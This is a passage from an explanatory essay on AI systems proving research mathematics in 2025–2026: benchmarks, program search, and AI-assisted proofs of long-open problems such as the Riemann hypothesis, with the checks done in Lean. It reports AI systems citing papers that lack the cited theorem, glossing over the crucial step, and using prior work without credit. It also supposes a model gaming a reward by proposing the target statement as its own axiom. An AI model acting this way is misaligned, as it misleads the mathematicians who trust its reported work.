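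Some of these successes were substantial. Problem 6, about the irreducible elements of certain lattices, had taken its two authors four to five months of serious effort, and two of the systems gave essentially flawless proofs. On Problem 5, about a randomly driven heat equation, ProofCouncil used a different method from the human authors and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. Other solutions relied more on the literature. Problem 2, by Richard Schwartz, was a variant of a theorem about paper Möbius bands that he had recently published. The three systems that solved it all adapted his earlier proof without properly acknowledging how much they had taken from it.

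The failures often occurred at the hardest step. Referees repeatedly found that a solution covered routine points in great detail, then passed over the crucial one with a phrase such as "standard arguments" or a citation to a paper that did not contain the result. No system made substantial progress on Problem 4, in metric geometry. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's purported solution cited a theorem essentially equivalent to the problem and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such theorem.

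In most of the problems, the system had to find the answer as well as prove it. Problem 7 asked whether a certain kind of space can always be shrunk to a point, and all four systems found counterexamples. The human authors had first spent two or three hours trying to prove a claim in the opposite direction. Problem 1, in mathematical logic, asked whether a structure with certain properties exists. Three systems constructed one, while Momus tried to prove that none exists. Problem 3 asked for all the probabilities p at which a particular inequality holds. The human answer was incomplete. It covered values up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and its authors suspected that finding the full range would be about as hard as a conjecture that had been only partly solved in almost 40 years. ProofCouncil passed with a different partial answer, which included a family of values that appears to be new.

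First Proof (2026) published the results of a third round in October. The human proofs could now be up to twelve pages long. Under a new scoring rule, described in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026), correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and a solution counted as correct at 0.5 or more. A system therefore did better to submit nothing than to submit a proof it had identified as wrong. ProofCouncil answered nine of the ten problems correctly, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seven and a harness called MerLean four. Siege, an entry from Anthropic that used Claude Opus 5.5, answered three correctly and declined to submit five. Between them, the systems solved all ten problems. GPT-6 Astra's run cost $36 and ProofCouncil's $1,888.

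*From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the second and third rounds into one success rate, because both the problems and the scoring had changed. The third round alone had few problems. But nine of the ten research proofs were correct, and they were written without human help and graded by specialists who did not know their source. This is strong evidence that AI systems can decide new statements when a fairly short proof exists.

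The third round also shows that an olympiad score is a poor guide to research ability. According to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026), the fifth system, Humanize, used Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model whose weights anyone can download. Das had reported a perfect olympiad score for Kimi K3 three months earlier, but every solution Humanize submitted contained major errors.

First Proof resembles the olympiad in that every result the organisers hold is known to have a proof within a certain length. It does not test whether a system can recognise that a statement has no proof, or find a good reason to accept a new axiom. Abouzaid and colleagues write that conjectures, definitions and frameworks matter at least as much in mathematics as proofs, and that they have no concrete proposal for an experiment to measure whether AI can produce good ones.

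### FunSearch and the cap set problem

Program search can be used on a problem whose answer nobody knows, as long as a program can score attempted answers. Google DeepMind's FunSearch, published in December 2023, applied this method to a problem about points in a grid.

Each list of n numbers, where every number is 0, 1 or 2, can be treated as a point in n dimensions. There are 3ⁿ such points. Three different points form a line if, in each position, their entries are all the same or all different. A cap set is a set of points that contains no such line, and the problem is to find the largest one in each dimension.

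In dimension 2 the grid has nine points, and the four points 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a cap set. Any two points determine the third point of their line. For 00 and 01 it is 02, because 0 + 0 + 0 = 0 in the first position and 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 in the second. For 00 and 10 it is 20, for 01 and 11 it is 21, and for 10 and 11 it is 12. The pairs 00, 11 and 01, 10 both give 22. None of these third points is among the original four, so the set contains no line. They are the five remaining points of the grid, so adding any of them would complete a line.

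The largest cap sets in dimensions 1 to 6 have 2, 4, 9, 20, 45 and 112 points. In dimension 8 there are 6,561 points to choose from. Pairing each point of a largest cap set in dimension 2 with each point of one in dimension 6 gives a cap set in dimension 8 with 4 × 112 = 448 points. Mathematicians had already found one with 496 points before FunSearch found one with 512.

FunSearch searched for a short function that gives each of the 6,561 points a priority, rather than searching for the set directly. A fixed program written by people then went through the points from highest priority to lowest, adding each one to the set unless it would complete a line. The order greatly affects the size of the final set.

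FunSearch repeated the same cycle a very large number of times. A language model received a few of the best functions so far and wrote a new one. An evaluator ran the new function to build the set, then counted the set's points. If the function crashed or took too long, FunSearch discarded it. Otherwise it stored the function with its score, and functions with higher scores were more likely to appear in later prompts. FunSearch also kept several separate populations so that one early success would not take over the search.

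Most of what the language model wrote was useless, but the evaluator caught every failure. Anyone can check the final result without trusting FunSearch. A set of 512 points has 130,816 pairs, and a simple program can compute the third point for each pair and confirm that it is not in the set. The claim that such a cap set exists is a Σ⁰₁ statement, so one example proves it.

Proving that 512 is the maximum would require ruling out every set of 513 points. The number of these sets has more than 700 digits, which is too many to check one by one, so a proof would need a general argument. FunSearch does not produce such arguments. If it runs for a month without finding a cap set of 513 points, this may be because none exists or because the search was not good enough.

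### AlphaEvolve

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, which uses the same cycle on a larger scale. According to Quanta Magazine, the company's Gemini models write Python programs that can be hundreds of lines long, and the system evolves these programs towards better solutions.

One of AlphaEvolve's first results was about multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. The method taught in schools multiplies two 2 by 2 matrices with eight multiplications of entries. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. A 4 by 4 matrix is a 2 by 2 arrangement of 2 by 2 blocks, so using Strassen's method on the blocks and again inside them takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications instead of 64. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48 for matrices of complex numbers. One can check it by expanding the formulas and comparing each of the 16 resulting entries with the definition.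 In June 2025 Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic published a method that also takes 48 but does not need complex numbers.

Another result concerned the kissing number, which is the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in the plane, as one can see with coins, and 12 in three dimensions. In dimension 11 the best known arrangement had 592 spheres, and AlphaEvolve found one with 593. Two spheres that touch the central one do not overlap if the directions to their centres differ by at least 60 degrees, and a program can check all 175,528 pairs in exact arithmetic. Mathematicians had also proved that at most 868 spheres fit, so the new arrangement narrowed the range of possible answers only slightly.

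The company chose which of these first results to announce. A November 2025 study by Terence Tao, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Bogdan Georgiev and Adam Wagner gives a better idea of how often the method works. They tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from several areas of mathematics. Quanta Magazine reports that it slightly improved on the best known result in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in eight. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the field might have obtained any one of the results in a few months. The team lacked expertise in many of the fields and typically needed a day or two for each problem.

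Sometimes the most interesting part of a search result is something nobody was looking for. In October 2025 five mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to study the possible orders of a deck of cards. Certain swaps of two cards lead from one order to another, and the orders between two given ones form a network. The mathematicians wanted networks that maximised a particular measure of complexity, and AlphaEvolve produced a program of about 50 lines. One of the five, Jordan Ellenberg, noticed that the program became much shorter when the number of cards was a power of 2. By studying this case, the group discovered that the networks contained enormous higher-dimensional cubes, which specialists had overlooked for 50 years. The mathematicians recognised the cubes and saw why they mattered, while the evaluator had scored only the measure of complexity.

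None of the three record problems can be independent of ZFC. A fixed dimension has only finitely many sets of grid points, so checking them all would in principle give the size of the largest cap set. The other two problems are about whether finitely many real or complex numbers can satisfy certain equations and inequalities. Tarski's method for deciding Euclidean geometry also decides these, although in practice it would take far too long. The new records show that AI can find rare objects in huge spaces, but they come from questions that can certainly be settled in ZFC.

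### What a checker can reward

AlphaProof learns from Lean's verdicts, and FunSearch and AlphaEvolve select programs by an evaluator's score. An independent statement provides neither kind of feedback.

If a system like AlphaProof tried to settle the continuum hypothesis (CH), Lean would reject every attempt, because CH can be neither proved nor disproved in Lean. The system would have no successful step to learn from. It also could not infer from its failures that CH is independent, because it would fail in the same way on a provable statement that was still too hard for it.

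Program search cannot look for a counterexample to CH directly, because an evaluator cannot take an infinite set of real numbers as input. One could search instead for a formula that defines the set, but the evaluator would then need a proof that the set has an intermediate size, which ZFC cannot provide.

Related tasks do have a training signal. Lean can check proofs of independence, as it did for Han and van Doorn, so one could train a system to find them as it would other proofs. Training could also reward a Lean-checked proof that some new axiom implies CH, but it would give the same reward for a proof that another axiom implies the negation of CH. A system could most easily earn the first reward by proposing CH itself as the axiom.

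An AI system might be able to give a good reason for an axiom even without a direct signal. Skills learned on problems with a checker may carry over to problems without one, as they did when general-purpose models improved at olympiad proofs in ordinary language. But high scores on problems with a checker cannot show whether this has happened for axioms.

People could supply the missing scores. First Proof's referees already judge some qualities that Lean cannot check. Problem 9 in the second round was to find a combinatorial interpretation of certain coefficients, and three systems gave correct ones. The referees thought ProofCouncil's was the nicest of the three, but more contrived than the human authors' version. Set theorists could grade arguments for axioms in a similar way, and developers could train a model on the grades. But the referees were comparing interpretations that they could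 prove correct, and no such proof is available for an axiom that decides CH. The model would learn to write arguments that set theorists find convincing, and those arguments would be only as reliable a guide to an axiom's truth as the set theorists' own judgment.

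## Long-open problems that AI has solved

AI systems solved all the problems in this section in 2026, some with a mathematician guiding the work and some without. The oldest problem dates from 1859. These problems had no known solutions, unlike those in the olympiads and First Proof, and no scoring program written in advance, unlike those in the program searches.

### The unit-distance conjecture

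Among n points in the plane, how many pairs can be exactly distance 1 apart? Points in a row with spacing 1 give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n. In 1946 Paul Erdős noticed that a finer grid gives more pairs, because many slanting distances in a grid are equal. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so in the grid with spacing 1, every point away from the edge has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid until that distance is 1 gives each such point 16 partners instead of four. Using 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 in place of 65 gives 32. Each further prime of the right kind doubles the number of partners but also requires a larger grid. The best compromise gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. Since log log n grows without limit, the exponent slowly approaches 1.

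Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. Other mathematicians had found some evidence for this by proving that the conjecture holds for most ways of measuring distance in the plane. But it is false for ordinary distance. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry* (OpenAI, 2026) that an internal model had proved that for some fixed δ > 0 and infinitely many n, there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs.

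The proof starts by treating each grid point (a, b) as the complex number a + bi. These numbers factorise into primes much as whole numbers do. The number 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i). The two factors have the same length, so their quotient, (3 + 4i)/5, has length exactly 1. Many primes that split in this way give many numbers of length 1, and therefore many unit distances. The model replaced a + bi with numbers from larger systems, called algebraic number fields, where a prime can split into more factors. Moving to a larger field usually cancels the gain, because its whole numbers are more thinly spread. To show that suitable fields exist, the model used a theory that Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich developed in the 1960s. Number theorists knew the theory well, but nobody had expected it to matter for distances in the plane.

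OpenAI was testing a general-purpose reasoning model on a collection of Erdős's problems. It had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this question. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. The original argument gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that 0.014 works. The best upper bound on the exponent is still 4/3, from 1984, so the true growth rate remains unknown. Thomas Bloom, who contributed to the companion paper, gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether the proof had taught people anything about the problem. He said it showed that constructions from number theory can do more in geometry than anyone had suspected.

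### Primitive sets and cycle covers

A set of whole numbers above 1 is primitive if no member divides another. The primes form a primitive set, and so do the numbers from 51 to 100. In 1935 Erdős proved that the sum of 1/(a log a) over all members a of a primitive set never exceeds a certain constant. Problem 1196 in the online collection of his problems is whether, when every member is at least x, this sum is at most 1, apart from an error that vanishes as x grows. Jared Lichtman had proved a bound of about 1.40.

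In April 2026 Liam Price, an amateur, put the problem to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, which found a proof that the answer is yes. Lichtman and Terence Tao then shortened it. One can describe the idea as a random walk that starts at a very large number and repeatedly divides by prime powers, choosing each power of a prime p with probability proportional to log p. From 12, the walk can divide by 2, 4 or 3, with weights log 2, log 2 and log 3, which add up to log 12. It therefore goes to 6 with probability 0.28, to 3 with probability 0.28 and to 4 with probability 0.44.

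Each number on the walk divides all the earlier ones, so the walk can visit at most one member of a primitive set. The probabilities of visiting the set's members therefore add up to at most 1. If the starting point is random in a suitable way, the probability of visiting a large number a is almost exactly 1/(a log a), which gives the bound Erdős wanted. The formula for the weights was standard in textbooks on prime numbers, but people working on primitive sets had not used it in this way.

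The cycle double cover conjecture, which AI solved in July 2026, is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. It says that if a graph stays connected no matter which single edge is removed, then one can choose cycles (closed routes that visit no point twice) so that every edge lies on exactly two of them. On a cube, the outlines of the six faces are such cycles. The same method works for every such graph that can be drawn on paper without edges crossing, so the difficulty was in the remaining graphs. George Szekeres and Paul Seymour proposed the conjecture independently in the 1970s.

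### The Jacobian conjecture and VP ≠ VNP

A polynomial map sends points to points by formulas that use only addition and multiplication. For example, one polynomial map sends (x, y) to (x + y², y), and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant of a map measures how much it stretches or shrinks small regions near each point. If a second polynomial map undoes the first, this determinant is a non-zero constant. In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller suggested the converse, that every polynomial map with a non-zero constant determinant can be undone by another polynomial map.

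Several mathematicians published proofs of the Jacobian conjecture, but every proof contained a mistake. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, reported that the company's Fable model had found a counterexample. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) mentions this result among Alpöge's earlier successes with AI. A counterexample to this conjecture is easy to check. One expands the determinant to see that it is constant, then finds two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse.

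VP ≠ VNP required a different kind of proof, because it meant showing that something is impossible. The problem compares two quantities computed from a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In larger tables, too, the permanent has the same products as the determinant but no minus signs. A table with 20 rows has more than two quintillion products. Adding a multiple of one row to another does not change the determinant, so we can compute it quickly by first turning most of the table into zeros, but this shortcut does not work for the permanent.

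Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. His conjecture, known as VP ≠ VNP, implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows. Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, both with versions in Lean. The result is an algebraic counterpart of, but does not imply, P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have no fast algorithm even though their solutions are easy to check. A proof of VP ≠ VNP has to exclude every possible way of combining additions and multiplications, which no search through examples could do.

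### Blowup in fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid such as water moves. Motion that starts smooth might stay smooth forever, or the speed at some point might become infinite after a finite time, which mathematicians call blowup. Determining which is true became one of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. Under the official statement, a solution can be either a proof that motion stays smooth or an example where it does not, and the example may include a smooth outside force that stirs the fluid.

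To see how blowup might happen, suppose a swirl of fluid could turn into a copy of itself at half the size. Under these equations, the copy would move twice as fast and change four times as quickly. If the first halving took one second, the next would take a quarter of a second and the one after that a sixteenth. Infinitely many halvings would take only 4/3 seconds in total, by which time the speed would be infinite. The fluid would have enough energy for this, because each copy would have an eighth of the volume and four times the energy per unit of volume, and so would need only half the energy of the one before.

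Tao (2014), in *Finite time blowup for an averaged three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equation*, turned this observation into a theorem. He changed the equations so that they still obeyed the energy law and essentially all the usual upper bounds, then constructed a solution of the changed equations that blows up. Any proof that real fluids stay smooth would therefore have to use a more specific property of the true equations.

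The first AI-assisted proofs of blowup, published in September 2026, allowed an outside force to act on the fluid. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster gave examples for several equations simpler than Navier–Stokes, including the Euler equations, which leave out friction. They built on a method by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, which Tao (2026) explained after Buckmaster described it to him. The method starts with a smooth flow and adds a small, rapidly varying ripple in one place. The slowly varying parts of the flow amplify the ripple exponentially, while the ripple hardly affects them. Just before blowup, the ripple dominates the flow and becomes the slowly varying part that amplifies the next, finer ripple.

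On 8 September OpenAI announced a solution for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves, also with a smooth force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Buckmaster said the company had taken up the method after hearing of the unpublished work with Alpöge, but OpenAI denied having seen that work. OpenAI provided a written proof and a Lean proof. The mathematicians Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen later showed that the two proofs do not correspond (summarised in Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The Lean proof can therefore certify the theorem, but it does not show that the written argument works.

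A proof of blowup without any force followed on 20 November. Alpöge and Buckmaster, using AI heavily, computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, much like the imaginary swirl above, and then proved that an exact solution exists close to it. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, says experts had expected that this strategy might work. The result has a Lean proof and a paper that people can read in principle, though Tao thought it still needed to be written up properly. The same two mathematicians and Matei Coiculescu had already done this for the Euler equations, in a paper people can follow.

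### The Riemann hypothesis before November

The Riemann hypothesis is the conjecture that the zeta function's non-real zeros all have real part 1/2. The positions of these zeros determine how evenly the primes are distributed. If some zero has real part θ, the number of primes up to x must sometimes differ from the standard estimate by roughly x^θ. For x = 10¹⁰⁰, that error is about 10⁵⁰ if θ is 1/2 and about 10⁹⁹ if θ is 0.99.

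Mathematicians have known since 1896 that no zero has real part 1, which was enough to show that the standard estimate is right on average. Later work showed that the zeros lie a little further to the left, but the proven margin shrank towards nothing for zeros higher up, so nobody could rule out zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 1. The "quasi-Riemann hypothesis" is that some strip of fixed width, just to the left of the line where the real part is 1, contains no zeros.

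OpenAI published a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, on 6 October 2026. *This is normal bad work* (Huiberts, 2026) criticised the 372 results that included this proof for their poor exposition and missing credit. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), specialists had expected any proof to need new concepts, but this one connected ideas they already had, some from work by Maksym Radziwiłł and Alexander Dunn. Radziwiłł said that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from the weaker one. Within two weeks, number theorists were starting to understand how the proof worked.

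Tao called it the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years and predicted that a team of people and AI might prove the full Riemann hypothesis by 2050. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a remark that a week before the announcement, forecasters still expected a proof in about 2035.

### The proof by Alpöge and Claude

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found over months of work with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. These functions are related to the zeta function and describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, …. Alpöge chose the overall direction, but wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

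The proof derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov introduced in 1969 for a simpler version of the problem, which was to bound the number of solutions of an equation in arithmetic with remainders modulo a prime. Stepanov constructed a polynomial that vanishes more than once at every solution. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros, counting repeats. If it vanishes m times at each solution, there are at most D/m solutions, so a large m gives a strong bound.

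The obstacle for the primes is that "vanishing several times" is a statement about derivatives, and one cannot differentiate a whole number. Maier (2026) reports in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea for getting around this. The proof imitates repeated vanishing with a long chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is a standard construction that turns a highly symmetric function attached to one group of matrices into a similar function attached to another. The chain's length grows like the square root of the number of terms, so a sum over the numbers up to 10,000 would need roughly 100 lifts.

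This chain leads to a bound on a particular sum over primes. Let Λ(n) be log p if n is a power of a prime p, and 0 otherwise. For any y, define

G(y) = Σ Λ(n) · (y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ) · y,

where the sum is over all n up to y and γ ≈ 0.577. The terms after the sum subtract its expected size, so G(y) measures how far the primes depart from their average behaviour. For y = 10, the prime powers are 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The sum is 9.11, its expected size is 7.25, and G(10) is 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, G(y) always stays within about 0.046 · √y of log 2π, which is 1.84.

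*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online guide to the Lean code, divides the rest into three steps. The first, by far the hardest, uses the theta lifts to show that certain combinations of sums like G never rise much above √x for any x between Y and Y^(3/2), where Y can be arbitrarily large. The second step uses the fact that a zero with real part β adds to G a wave whose height grows like y^β. If β were greater than 1/2, the waves would eventually rise above the bound, so no zero lies to the right of the line. An upper bound is enough here because the waves go up as well as down. The last step rules out zeros to the left of the line, because a symmetry that Bernhard Riemann already knew would give each one a partner on the right.

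### How people checked it

Alpöge released 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines with no comments, but published no paper. A version in ordinary language, drafted with Claude, ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge decided not to post it. The short note that came with the code made little sense even to specialists. One of them told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that the Lean code was the only reason to take the announcement seriously.

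Eight days earlier, Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist who works on formal proofs, had by chance published four questions to ask about an AI-written Lean proof: whether the formal statement means what it should, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a joint statement by the Lean and Mathlib communities dated 21 November, answers all four and expresses "full confidence" in the proof.

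The statement of the hypothesis came from Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematics library, where experts had examined it long before. The hypothesis is that if the zeta function is 0 at s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of s is 1/2. The exclusion of 1 is a technicality, since the zeta function has no value there but Lean assigns every function a value everywhere.

Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two comparison programs confirmed that the final theorem was Mathlib's statement of the Riemann Hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the Mathlib files in use were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, so nobody had changed the definition of zeta. To guard against a bug in Lean, volunteers also ran several independently written checkers. One, nanoda, took 28 minutes on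 80 processor threads. Two others come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they never accept a false theorem. A few checkers could not process the proof until someone installed a newer version or raised a time limit, but none rejected it.

Sutherland's check also lists every axiom on which the result depends. There are three, and they are the standard ones for mathematics in Lean:

- propositional extensionality, by which two statements that imply each other count as equal;
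- quotient soundness, by which one may treat equivalent objects as the same object, as when 1/2 and 2/4 are the same fraction;
- choice, by which one may pick a member of anything non-empty.

This list would expose most ways of cheating. For example, Lean lets an author skip a step by writing "sorry", but the list for any theorem that relies on that step will then include an extra axiom.

The list does not cover the strength of Lean's logic before any axioms are added. That logic goes somewhat beyond ZFC, so strictly the certificate shows only that the Riemann hypothesis follows from ZFC plus the existence of some inaccessible cardinals. In principle, ZFC alone might be too weak. A similar doubt arose over Fermat's last theorem, because Andrew Wiles's proof relied on work that used such large sets for convenience. The philosopher Colin McLarty later showed that the general machinery needs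 far less than ZFC. The new proof draws on the same kind of number theory, so the stronger axioms are probably a convenience here too, but none of the checks tested this.

Within days, on 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original's length. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, put it through Lean's strictest test, which requires six separate checkers to accept a proof. All six accepted it after five hours. Rubinstein had also run a full check of the long version.

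### A rival proof by hand

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil's *Hurried Announcement* (2026) presented Alessandro Masullo's draft proof of the same generalised hypothesis, written entirely without AI. Brian Conrad of Stanford had been studying the proof for months, and Vakil wrote that it was looking good so far. The plan had been to polish it for a year before announcing it. Newspapers presented the two proofs as a contest between people and machines.

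Unlike the 17 million lines of Lean, the draft is 940 pages of ordinary mathematical prose that people can read. But no machine had checked it. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. Mowshowitz writes that, by Masullo's own account, the draft is far from ready. AI models also raise false alarms about proofs, so the reports alone do not show that Masullo's approach fails. For now, only the Lean proof has established the theorem.

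### True, and not yet understood

Persiflage (2026) responded to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis (RH) with "Amazing! Now the work on RH can begin" in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, a post on the number theorist Frank Calegari's blog. Work remains because mathematicians wanted at least two things from a proof, and so far they have only one.

They wanted to know that the hypothesis is true. Thousands of published theorems assume it or its generalisation, and for these any correct proof will do. One example is Gary Miller's 1976 test for prime numbers, which checks whether n is prime by trying a series of small numbers on it. If the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions holds, the test only has to try numbers up to 2(log n)², or about 106,000 of them when n has 100 digits. For 50 years the proof that this always works rested on an unproved assumption. That assumption has now been proved,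 and programmers can rely on the test without knowing anything about theta lifts.

Mathematicians also wanted to know why the hypothesis is true, and a certificate is much less useful for that. The proof covers only Dirichlet L-functions. Number theorists expect the same statement to hold for many other L-functions, and to extend the proof they will have to find out which features of the Dirichlet case it depends on. Maier reports that nobody, including Alpöge, can yet explain the argument from beginning to end. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It reduces the hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but proves none of them outright.

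Conrad told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Persiflage disagreed. Until recently a proof could exist only if somebody understood it, but the two have come apart, and throwing away a correct proof would help nobody. On this view, Alpöge did not claim credit in the usual sense, and had done something closer to finding a book that everyone can now try to read. (A footnote takes some of this back, because the comparison makes Alpöge's part in the work sound too passive.)

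In September, before anyone had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, Tao (2026) warned that an AI-generated solution could spoil it as a source of further advances. Engineers model fluids well without the theorem, so the problem was valuable mainly for the methods people would invent while trying to solve it. If a solution provides no usable methods, much of that value may be lost, along with the incentive to keep looking for them.

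Several of this year's cases are more encouraging. Experts began to make sense of the quasi-Riemann proof within two weeks, and the unit-distance proof led to a readable companion paper and an improvement made by hand. The Lean proof of the full hypothesis shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days, which suggests that much of its original length was unrelated to the theorem's difficulty. But at 76,000 lines it is still very long, and shortening a formal proof does not by itself explain the theorem.

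The Riemann hypothesis is therefore settled in the sense that it has been decided, and understanding can come later. But we would need to understand the reasons for a new axiom to settle the continuum hypothesis (CH) before accepting it, because only those reasons could justify accepting it.

### Guesses that famous problems were independent

A proof or a refutation from accepted axioms settled every problem in this section. Mathematicians had wondered whether some of these problems and their close relatives could be settled this way.

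In 2018 Michael Atiyah, one of the leading mathematicians of the twentieth century, released a paper that claimed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, but other mathematicians did not accept the proof. He also wrote in the paper that he expected the most general version of the hypothesis to be undecidable in Gödel's sense, meaning independent of the axioms. Gregory Chaitin's *Thoughts on the Riemann Hypothesis* had earlier discussed whether mathematicians should adopt the hypothesis as a new axiom. Before Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem, people asked whether it might be independent too.

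Computer scientists also wondered whether P ≠ NP might be independent of ZFC. In 1976 Juris Hartmanis and John Hopcroft constructed an artificial variant of the question that is independent, and in 2003 Aaronson wrote a survey on whether the original question might be too. VP ≠ VNP is a different statement, but it had resisted proof for almost as long and for what looked like similar reasons.

In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas designed flows of an ideal fluid, in a curved space, that can carry out any computation. No algorithm can therefore predict in every case whether a particle in such a flow will reach a given region. This algorithmic undecidability is different from independence from the axioms, so the result left open whether ZFC could settle the single question of whether blowup ever happens. The proofs of 2026 show that accepted axioms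 can settle it.

The new proof does not refute Atiyah's guess, which was about the most general version of the Riemann hypothesis, because it covers only the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions. Any guess that the original hypothesis could not be proved was wrong, unless it concerned ZFC alone and the proof really does need Lean's extra strength. The main evidence for such guesses was that very good mathematicians had tried for a long time and failed. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis after 167 years shows how weak that evidence is, as does the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which used ideas that specialists already had.

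These guesses never had much other support. Nobody had models for the Riemann hypothesis like those that Gödel and Cohen built for CH, and forcing could not have supplied them, since it does not change the truth of arithmetical statements. The independence of CH is a theorem, so there is no reason to doubt it however many guesses of independence AI overturns.

These successes also do not show that independence is rare among famous open problems. They include only problems that AI has proved or refuted, and an independent problem has no proof or refutation.

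## How often AI succeeds on lists of open problems

Mathematicians heard about the AI proofs of 2026 because the proofs worked. In a lecture that year, Tao listed several weaknesses of this kind of evidence. Adamczewski and Bloom quote one of them in *FrontierMath Erdős*: "Successes are announced and failures are not." Calculating a success rate also requires knowing how many problems the systems tried. Several lists of problems now make a rough estimate possible, but they differ in how the problems were chosen and what counts as a solution.

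### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős posed thousands of questions in papers and letters, often with a cash prize. In 2023 the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website. It listed 1,217 problems in August 2026, 565 solved and 652 open, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where language models do relatively well. Some are central to their fields, while others had received almost no attention for decades.

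"Open" on the site meant that Bloom knew of no solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had not known about, and Weil deleted the announcement after Bloom objected. Two months later Liam Price and Kevin Barreto posted an AI solution to Problem 333, which they believed was the first that an AI had found by itself. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had answered the question in 1977. Their next AI solution, to Problem 728, came in January 2026, and nobody could find an earlier one.

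Google DeepMind has gone through the list systematically twice. In January 2026 one of its teams reported running its Gemini model on 700 conjectures marked open. The team found four new solutions (0.6%) and nine old ones that people had forgotten. In May another team reported that a stronger system had resolved 9 of 353 (2.5%) for a few hundred dollars per problem. Adamczewski and Bloom explain that these 353 were formal statements, some of which were parts or variants of the same problem. The nine statements belonged to seven problems, and the system had unambiguously resolved only four of those.

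Willems reports in *Erdős problems in the AI era* that the share of resolved problems in the whole database has risen from 35.5% to 47.2%. The increase does not measure AI's success rate, because it includes problems that people solved without AI. A problem's status can also change merely because somebody noticed an old solution.

### Bloom's 68 hardest and most interesting problems

Bloom has criticised the use of his full list to measure AI progress. Many of the problems that AI solved were obscure, and their solutions were simple modifications of well-known techniques. For FrontierMath Erdős, a test run by the research organisation Epoch AI, he therefore chose 68 conjectures that seemed both difficult and interesting. He required that a human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal. All 68 were open in August 2026.

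Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports how five AI models did on 68 conjectures, each of which they had to prove or refute in Lean without human help or internet access. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the conjectures, or 3%. The other four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, resolved none. Bloom estimated that AI had previously solved about three to five Erdős problems of this standard.

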